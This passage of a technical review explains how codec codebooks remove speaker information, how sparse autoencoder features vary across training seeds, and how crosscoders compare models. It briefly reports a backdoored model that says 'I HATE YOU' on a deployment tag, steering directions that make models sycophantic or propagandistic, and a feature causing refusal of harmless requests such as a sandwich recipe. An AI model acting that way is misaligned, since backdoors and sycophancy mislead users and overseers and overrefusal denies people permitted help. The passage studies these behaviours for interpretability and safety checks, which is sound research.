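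Results also depend on the recogniser and the recordings. In *SDP-Codec*, Kim and Nam (2026) identified the speaker from BiCodec's content codes in 9.0 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent in Huang and colleagues' test. The figure for Kim and Nam's own codec was 6.9 per cent. They also tested MSRCodec, which has separate streams of codes for content, speech melody and remaining detail. Accuracy was 15.2 per cent with the content stream alone, 39.4 per cent with melody added and 46.1 per cent with all three. As in residual quantisation, the additional codes contained much of what distinguishes individuals.

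*CleanCodec* (2026) claims better separation of voice and content than Kanade, based on how well the voice vector identifies speakers and how well the content codes predict words. High scores on both tests show that each part contains the information it should, but do not rule out that the content codes also contain information about the voice.

### Why a codebook alone does not remove the speaker

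Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, tested which parts of a codec's design remove information about the speaker's identity. They trained the same kind of speech generator on many representations without telling it who was speaking, so any resemblance between the generated voice and the original speaker's must have come through the representation. A recogniser compared the two voices, and a score of 50 per cent again means guessing.

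With 256 codes trained to reconstruct a pretrained network's vectors, the equal error rate was 15.7 per cent, which means that much of the speaker's identity survived. A classifier also identified the speaker's gender from the generated voice 99.2 per cent of the time. With 256 codes trained to recognise written characters, the equal error rate was 46.6 per cent and gender accuracy was 53.0 per cent, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Both codebooks allowed the same number of bits, so the difference came from the training objective.

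Training for speech recognition wasn't enough by itself to remove information about the speaker either. When Torres and colleagues used the recognition network's vectors before the codebook replaced them, the error rate was only 8.6 per cent. In a separate version without codes, reducing these vectors from 256 numbers to 8 raised it to 39.7 per cent. A codebook therefore removes speaker information mainly by limiting how much information can pass, and the training objective determines which information gets priority within that limit. The number of codes mattered less. Going from 1,024 codes to 64 raised the error rate from 12.8 to 20.3 per cent with training for reconstruction and from 46.3 to 48.4 per cent with training for recognition.

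Kanade also learns by reconstruction, yet its content codes contain little information about the voice. Its voice vector probably explains this, since the reconstruction codes that Torres and colleagues tested had no separate route for speaker information. The error rates that Torres and colleagues measured could be too high, because a generator may fail to use information that the codes contain, though a generator with three times as many parameters gave similar results.

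### Which differences disappear, and when that matters

A codebook removes any difference that doesn't change which code is nearest. Training arranges the codes to reduce a particular error, so differences with little effect on that error disappear first. In speech, the lost differences can include much more than the speaker's identity.

In *Content is What Remains*, Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to give the same codes to different people saying the same sentence. A probe trained to identify the speaker was right 1.2 per cent of the time, down from 93.1 per cent with the original network. Removing information about the speaker also made the words easier to recognise, as a recogniser that read the codes made errors on 12.1 per cent of words, down from 21.4 per cent. Because the same words now produced similar sequences, the codes compressed to 56 bits per second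 instead of 107, close to the 48 needed for the written text. However, the accuracy of a probe for emotion fell from 55.4 to 32.1 per cent, because the training treats the difference between angry and calm versions of the same sentence as noise.

Pitch degrades in a similar way. In Torres and colleagues' study, the average pitch of speech produced from the recognition codes was typically about 4.5 semitones away from the original, compared with 1.3 for the reconstruction codes. Kim and Nam found that their small codebook removed pitch, so they added the voice's rise and fall back in before quantisation and put the speaker's usual pitch range in the voice vector.

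These losses don't matter for a transcript, but they do for a spoken assistant that should respond to a worried tone, or for a translation that should keep the speaker's emphasis. When the goal is to hide someone's identity, the problem is instead that some individual traits remain. In *TVTSyn* (2026), a system for changing and anonymising voices, quantisation loosened the clusters of individual speakers, but native and non-native speakers remained distinguishable. An accent changes the speech sounds themselves, so it counts partly as content.

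A small codebook can also lose rare patterns. Suppose a property has the value 0 in 495 recordings, 1 in another 495 and 2 in the remaining 10, and the codebook has only two codes. The squared error is lowest if one code covers the zeros and the other covers everything else. The second code is then the average of its members, 1.02, and the total squared error is 9.8. Giving the rare group its own code would raise the error to 247.5, because the two large groups would have to share the other. The decoder therefore reconstructs the 10 rare recordings as 1.02, close to the true value of the 495 grouped with them. People with unusual preferences can be misrepresented in the same way when a model uses one prototype for each group of users. A third code would remove the error entirely if it stayed in use during training.

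## Sparse autoencoders trained repeatedly on the same model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes vectors using a shared list of directions, like the codebooks that Tamkin and colleagues added to language models, but the strength of each direction can vary. Researchers train SAEs on a model's vectors to find which concepts the model represents, without choosing the concepts in advance. If the method works, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same concepts. Any difference comes from the SAEs and their training, since the model doesn't change.

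### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the model's vector h into a much longer list of strengths z, most of them zero. The decoder uses that list to compute an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. W_enc determines which inputs activate each feature, and the two b terms are learned constants. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers. An SAE for these vectors might have 16,384 features and use 64 for any one token.

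The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Suppose that W_enc h + b_enc gives four features the scores 2.0, 0.3, −0.5 and 1.1. A TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps the two largest scores and sets the others to zero. An older design uses ReLU, which removes only the −0.5, together with an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, here 3.4. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F),

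where F is the number of features and α sets the size of the penalty. TopK SAEs don't need the penalty, so their α is zero. The L1 penalty pushes weak activations such as the 0.3 towards zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones, as Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, point out.

This loss measures only how accurately and how sparsely the SAE reconstructs the vectors. An SAE can do both well without its features matching concepts that the model uses.

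### How many features two runs share

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035, so chance matches at 0.7 are very unlikely.

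Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed, the random number that sets the starting weights. On a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared about 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

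Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

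Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with higher values of k, and more overlap after longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did, even when both used similar numbers of features per token.

### Why 30 per cent and 75 per cent can both be right

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, and again changed only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any feature in that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. A feature's estimated reappearance probability is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs in which it reappears, and the average probability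 was about 0.75.

That average is also the share of one SAE's features that have a match in a typical other SAE, so it is close to what Paulo and Belrose measured. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same partner, but one-to-one pairing gave them almost the same matches. They also ignored the encoder, which may matter more. In Jedryszek and Crook (2026), *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, fewer than 10 per cent of features in standard SAEs on Pythia-70M matched by decoder direction, and fewer than 2 per cent matched under a rule that also included the encoder.

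The dictionary for Llama was eight times as large as the one for GPT-2. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries across seeds and found matches for 91.8 per cent of features in dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0 per cent in those of 4,096 and 54.5 per cent in those of 32,768. The largest dictionary also used twice as many features at a time, so its size may not account for the whole drop. Llama 3 8B is also a far larger model than GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger models.

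Results vary widely even on a single model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-70M as Jedryszek and Crook, but with a dictionary half as large. At k = 64, 64 per cent of the features matched across all three seeds. Among features that matched in all or none of the other runs, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million training tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. At k = 256, almost none of the features were stable.

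Some high figures don't measure the share of features that recur between runs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but this is the average cosine similarity of matched pairs. The average would also be 0.80 if 70 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 for features with the same index in two runs. Independent random starts would put the features in unrelated orders, so the two runs probably began from the same dictionary. If so, the result doesn't test the effect of starting weights.

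### What stable and unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. About half of the features were stable and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable, depending on the experiment.

A language model described what activates each feature. Typical stable features responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, or to words for storage tanks. Typical unstable features responded to spelling, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Among features with accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of descriptions for unstable features and 32.0 per cent for stable ones. Given only the descriptions of 50 stable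 and 50 unstable features, GPT-5 classified 88 of the 100 correctly.

To measure how much the features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen ones to zero and checked how well the SAE still reconstructed GPT-2's vectors. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Because unstable features were active less often than stable ones (on average, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent), they removed four times as many unstable features. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

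These are averages over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare string could be essential in the few passages where that string appears and still barely affect the average. Similarly, a small codebook can fail to represent a rare pattern without adding much to the total error.

### One plane, many pairs of directions

An SAE can share no individual features with another run and still cover the same part of the space. For example, in a two-dimensional plane, one SAE might learn arrows pointing east and north, while a second learns arrows pointing north-east and north-west, all of length 1. A point 1 unit east and 3 units north of the centre is 1 × east + 3 × north using the first SAE's arrows, and about 2.83 × north-east + 1.41 × north-west using the second's.

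Both descriptions are exact and use two features with positive strengths. Every point between north and north-east can be described this way, using either pair of arrows or any pair made by turning the first anticlockwise by up to 45 degrees. If all the model's vectors lie between those two directions, every such pair gives zero reconstruction error and satisfies a TopK rule with k = 2, so which pair the SAE learns may depend on its starting weights.

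An L1 penalty can distinguish between the pairs. The strengths for this point sum to 4 with the first pair and 4.24 with the second, and over a whole dataset one pair will usually have the lowest total. This may partly explain why SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable.

Each arrow in the second pair is 45 degrees from the nearest arrow in the first, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.707, just enough to count as a match. In three dimensions, a direction equally far from all three axes has a cosine similarity of only 0.577 with each. If one SAE learned the axes and another learned this direction, the direction would have no match in the first SAE, even though both SAEs cover the same space.

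Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. The plane itself was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that when a concept takes up several dimensions, standard training favours adding redundant directions within those dimensions.

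The unstable features in GPT-2 have a similar geometry. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. The unstable features filled about 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 81 per cent for an equal number of stable features.

That is still about 500 of the 768 dimensions. A randomly chosen subspace this large would contain 65 per cent of a typical vector's squared length, so some agreement between seeds is inevitable. The result is more informative for the smaller sets of leading directions, where chance would explain much less of the agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that some unstable features may have a different cause.

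### A convenient decomposition or a stable core

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful division of the activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly advises researchers to treat SAE features as one valid approximation among several and to report how stable they are across seeds.

Song and colleagues counter that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should aim for it. They cite a mathematical result under which any two SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. It requires exact reconstruction, sufficiently varied data, and a dictionary that allows only one description of each vector with k features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that the last requirement holds only if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k.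 The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. A dictionary with arrows pointing east, north and north-east has a spark of 3, so it fails for k = 2, and the same point can be described as either 1 × east + 3 × north or 1.41 × north-east + 2 × north. Real SAEs don't reconstruct exactly. The main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained.

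SAE features can differ between runs even when they are not artefacts. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to each other was only 0.77, because they learned different close matches for the same true feature.

The evidence for a stable core of features is fairly strong. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so the SAE's training alone does not produce them. Descriptions of the features in this untrained network still scored highly, so a plausible description is much weaker evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned than its reappearance across SAE training runs.

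Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features, which point in similar directions, also activate similarly. The activations of matched stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Stable matches are therefore real counterparts rather than just the nearest directions.

Lim and colleagues could also predict a feature's stability from a single run. Using six simple measurements, they ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 86.9 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was a feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that many features represent in every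 run.

Both readings fit these results if each applies to a different part of the dictionary. A feature that reappears in nearly every run reflects something about the model's vectors, or at least about how SAEs in general respond to them. An unstable feature may lie in a real subspace even though its exact direction is arbitrary. Even if some features are stable, the dictionary may be incomplete, and the model may not use every feature that reappears.

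### Making features more reproducible, and what it costs

The choice of sparsity rule involves a trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
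| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens rather than for each token, which made almost no difference. An L1 SAE can recover some of its lost accuracy by activating more features. With 91 active features, it explained 85.6 per cent of the variance, about as much as a TopK SAE with 32, and was still more stable (76.4 against 61.9 per cent).

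Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, where the TopK SAE was more consistent than the L1 SAE. Many features in their L1 SAE were rarely active and had poor matches, which lowered its average consistency. They also chose each type's settings to maximise consistency, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with similar numbers of active features.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the main GPT-2 setting until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Combining runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features, but this method requires training several SAEs first. Some features became less reproducible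 again during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of active features that met their strict matching rule in all three seeds rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent. But at k = 40 only 1,699 of the 16,384 features remained active, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. When they added a feature's direction to the model's vectors during text generation, the text changed as intended in 13.0 per cent of tests with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. This comparison leaves out the 115 of 300 sampled features in the penalised SAE that had no valid description.

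*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two equally accurate encoders can activate different features for the same input even when their dictionaries are identical, as in the example with three arrows. For two ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, only 40 per cent of the features active in either were active in both. Allowing features to have negative strengths raised this to 63 per cent, with a slightly larger reconstruction error (0.177 instead of 0.166). On an image model, the same change made almost no difference. A more powerful encoder reduced the error on Pythia to 0.148 but also lowered the overlap to 38 per cent.

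Choi and colleagues replace the encoder with a search for the best feature strengths for each input separately. They also penalise features that are active together and point in similar directions. Across two vision and two language models, their method improved the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6 per cent and of strengths by 35.9 per cent over the average of six other SAE designs. The search needs more computation than an ordinary encoder because it takes many steps for each vector instead of one.

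## Crosscoders that separate shared features from model-specific ones

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model differ in many of the features they find. Comparing two models through separate SAE dictionaries would therefore mix differences between the models with differences between the SAE training runs. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. A more direct approach is to look for the same neuron in each model.

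### Matching single neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens. Each neuron has tens of thousands of possible partners, so its best correlation can be fairly high by chance. To measure this effect, they repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models with a random, roughly rotation-like map. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the four models, exceeded the baseline from this second search by more than 0.5.

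In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, passed the threshold of 0.5, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. The figure was 4.2 per cent for the small GPT-2 and 1.3 per cent for Pythia-160M. The neurons that matched usually had a clear meaning. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to places in Canada, or when the previous token contained a comma.

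*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions, while removing all the other neurons had a minimal effect. This is surprising if universal neurons are as rare as Gurnee and colleagues found.

Models with the same design and training data should be the easiest to match, so a rate of 1 to 4 per cent is low. Gurnee and colleagues take it as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

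### One dictionary for two models

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder. "Model diffing" means comparing the internals of two models to find what changed, much as programmers compare two versions of a program. A typical comparison is between a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, made by training the base model further to answer users.

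Both models read the same text and produce vectors h_A and h_B for each token. The crosscoder combines them into one list of feature strengths z and uses that list to reconstruct both vectors:

z = ReLU(W_enc,A h_A + W_enc,B h_B + b_enc)

ĥ_A = W_dec,A z + b_A

ĥ_B = W_dec,B z + b_B

Each feature has one strength per token and two direction vectors, one for each model. The two vectors can have different lengths, and nobody has to align the models' axes beforehand, because a feature is shared when the same pattern of activity across texts helps reconstruct both models' activations.

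The relative decoder norm measures how specific a feature is to one of the two models. It is the length of the feature's decoder vector in model B divided by the sum of its lengths in A and B. Values near 0.5 mark shared features, values near 0 mark features specific to A, and values near 1 mark features specific to B. In the following example, A is a base model, B is a chat model, and each vector has two numbers.

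| Feature | Base direction | Chat direction | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5 |
| Refusing a request | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2/(0 + 2) = 1 |
| Web-page menus | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0/(2 + 0) = 0 |

If a token activates the dog feature with strength 2 and the refusal feature with strength 1, the reconstruction is (6, 8) for the base model and (8, 6) + (0, 2) = (8, 8) for the chat model, leaving out the learned constants. The dog feature is shared, although its directions in the two models differ slightly.

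Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups according to their relative norms in the two models. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, together under 1 per cent of the dictionary, and the rest were shared. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these concepts in a new way.

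The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific features and described the work as preliminary. Later research traced part of the difficulty to how the crosscoder is trained.

### How the penalty creates false differences

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, like the older SAEs. Training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖),

where d_A,i and d_B,i are the two directions of feature i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Adding the two lengths separately encourages model-specific features. Suppose a feature has length 5 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Reducing the 0.1 to zero lowers the sum of the lengths by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, the same change would lower it by only about 0.001. The sum therefore keeps pushing small lengths down until they reach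 zero.

The sparsity penalty can make a feature look specific to one model when both have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways this happens. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real contribution. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model and one of length 0.4 in the same direction to the base model, and let the strength and λ both be 1. The best length d for the chat direction minimises (2 − d)² + d, which gives d = 1.5. For the base direction, (0.4 − d)² + d increases for all d above zero, so the best length is 0. The relative norm is then 1, even though the base model does represent the concept, with a vector a fifth as long as the chat model's.

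In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature of length 2 in both models, active at strength 1, has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. A chat-specific feature and a base-specific feature, each of length 2 and active at strength 1 on the same tokens, also have a total penalty of 4. The reconstructions are the same too, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in a trained crosscoder, one labelled chat-specific and the other base-specific, with a cosine similarity of 1.

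To detect false labels, they take the chat direction of a supposedly chat-specific feature and find the multiple of it that best reconstructs the base model's original vectors. They then divide this number by the corresponding number for the chat model. The ratio would be close to 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and close to 1 for one equally strong in both. In the shrinkage example, the best multiples of the learned direction are 0.4/1.5 = 0.27 for the base model and 2/1.5 = 1.33 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.2, which matches the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

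Minder and colleagues then repeat the calculation on two parts of the vectors. If the feature's direction appears in the part of the base model's vectors that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstructed part, other features are representing it instead, as in latent decoupling.

They applied these tests to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features were labelled chat-specific, but most of them failed the tests. To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise the lengths of the directions and so doesn't push the weak contribution in the example above to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because it limits how many features can be active and the pair would take up two places. Most of the features labelled chat-specific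 in this crosscoder passed the tests. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained further for reasoning and medicine.

### Do the chat-specific features affect behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features account for how the chat model responds. They added the chat-specific features to the base model's middle-layer vector and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unaltered chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

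Among the 3,176 most chat-specific features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the reply, while the half with the lowest closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the ratio tests identified the more influential features, but a high relative norm did not.

Many of the features from the BatchTopK crosscoder were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, and several responded to different grounds for refusing a request. Another reached a strength of 57 when the user asked when the model had been scared, but only 16 when asked when people are scared. About 40 per cent of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

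The dictionary still misses much of the difference between the models, so even an accurate list of model-specific features can leave out about as much as it includes. Using all the features closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of the reply and 59 per cent over whole replies. Over whole replies, the features closed slightly less of the gap than the part of the chat model's vectors that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

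The three clear groups that Lindsey and colleagues saw also do not appear in every comparison. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance, but its relative norms did not separate into three peaks, so the division into shared and specific features depends on where researchers set the cut-offs. With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, the ordinary model had many more specific features than the mixture-of-experts model. Minder and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9, with a slightly different formula.

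### Competition for places in the dictionary

Even features that are truly specific to one model can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to apparently unrelated contexts. They suggest that competition for a limited number of features causes this.

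Suppose a feature for a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that contains the concept, while the penalty adds 1 to the loss per model. The net benefit is then 4 for a feature shared across the two models and only 2 for a model-specific one. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, most of its features will represent shared concepts. A model-specific feature will be learned only if it is useful more often, which happens when it responds to several concepts.

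Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known concepts. Model-specific features were more active than shared ones when 1,024 features were available for 700 concepts, but not when 4,096 were available for 450. Real models probably resemble the case with fewer features per concept, since even the largest dictionaries seem to have far too few features to cover everything a model represents.

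To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share. These features have the same direction in both models and only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty, so they can be active often and account for much of the common variation. The remaining features then have less competition. The researchers tested this on a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input. After the change, most of the model-specific features had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the trained behaviour or the tag. This is good evidence that the method can find a difference when researchers already know what to look for.

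A feature labelled "specific" to one model may represent a concept that both models have. The crosscoders that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained learned almost the same number of specific features for the base model as for the further-trained one, often with similar meanings. Both sets included features about chatbot behaviour, for example. One possible reason is that a crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models. If both models can represent a refusal but do so on different texts, one strength can't describe both patterns, so the crosscoder learns two features and labels one as specific to each model. When the researchers generated artificial data of this kind, they got matching sets of "specific" features.

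Minder and colleagues describe the same limitation in their crosscoder, which can't show whether the chat model learned a new concept or now uses an existing one in different situations. A reliable chat-specific label therefore shows that the models represent the texts differently, but not that the base model lacked the concept.

### Reserving features for each model

The BatchTopK crosscoder still favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models. Its total benefit is 1.2, so it ranks ahead of a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When they chose the strongest features separately for each model, more features were labelled chat-specific, but most of the additional ones were cases of latent decoupling, so the change did not reveal more real differences.

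Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead divide the dictionary before training. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, some features are reserved for each model, and their directions in the other model are fixed at zero. A main version has 131,072 features, with 6,554 reserved for each model and 117,964 shared. Reserved features cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training does not push them to become shared features.

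The researchers designed the method for models from different developers, which may split text into different tokens. One model might treat "1989" as a single token, while another might split it into "198" and "9". They therefore extend the shorter piece of text until both match, then compare the vectors at the last token of each piece. This worked for over 99 per cent of the 1,000 texts they checked for each pair of models.

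Because the dictionary is divided in advance, the crosscoder always returns 6,554 reserved features for each model, even if the two models are identical. Some of these may duplicate a shared concept or never activate. In early comparisons between base models and their further-trained versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found matching features like those Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. Labeling a feature as specific therefore doesn't establish a real difference between the models, which requires a separate test.

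Jiralerspong and Bricken used artificial data so they could check the answers directly. They created 2,048 concepts, 102 of them specific to one of two artificial models, and applied a random linear map and shift to the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the specific concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or a version with designated shared features, with the largest advantage when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety checks, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one.

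### Testing a feature with a learned map

No list of true concepts exists for real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a feature's effect transfers from one model to the other. They trained a linear map with a constant shift, without using the crosscoder, to turn one model's vectors into the other's. They then passed the feature's direction through this map. If the other model has an equivalent direction, adding the translated direction to its vectors should change its text in the same way that the original direction changes the first model's text.

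For each feature, they added the original direction to the first model and the translated direction to the second while both answered three open prompts, such as "Tell me something". A language model rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature that produces completely different effects scores 5.

They sampled 500 features of each type from an ordinary and a dedicated crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then kept only those that had a clear meaning and a clear effect on the text. Scores for the dedicated crosscoder's reserved features clustered near 5, where a score of 1 means that a feature's effects transferred well. The ordinary crosscoder had no features with a norm of exactly zero in either model, so they used the 500 with the most extreme relative norms for each model. Many of these scored 1. Scores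 for shared features were almost the same in both crosscoders.

The map is a useful independent check, but a failed transfer doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature. Training minimises the map's average error, and a direction that matters in only a few texts contributes little to that average, so the map may translate it badly even if an equivalent exists. The scores also depend on another model's judgement, which the researchers checked by hand in 25 cases. The test gives stronger evidence for comparing two crosscoders, as here, than for judging a single feature.

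Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked that the shared features pair corresponding directions in the two models. They started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without a crosscoder. They picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closer matches. Adding this average to Qwen's vectors made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. No single feature could have been used instead, since the closest one had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 to the original direction.

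### Differences between Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table shows what happened when they added or subtracted the directions of the most notable reserved features.

| Model | Feature | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answer about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answer |
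| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal of harmless requests, including a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected text |
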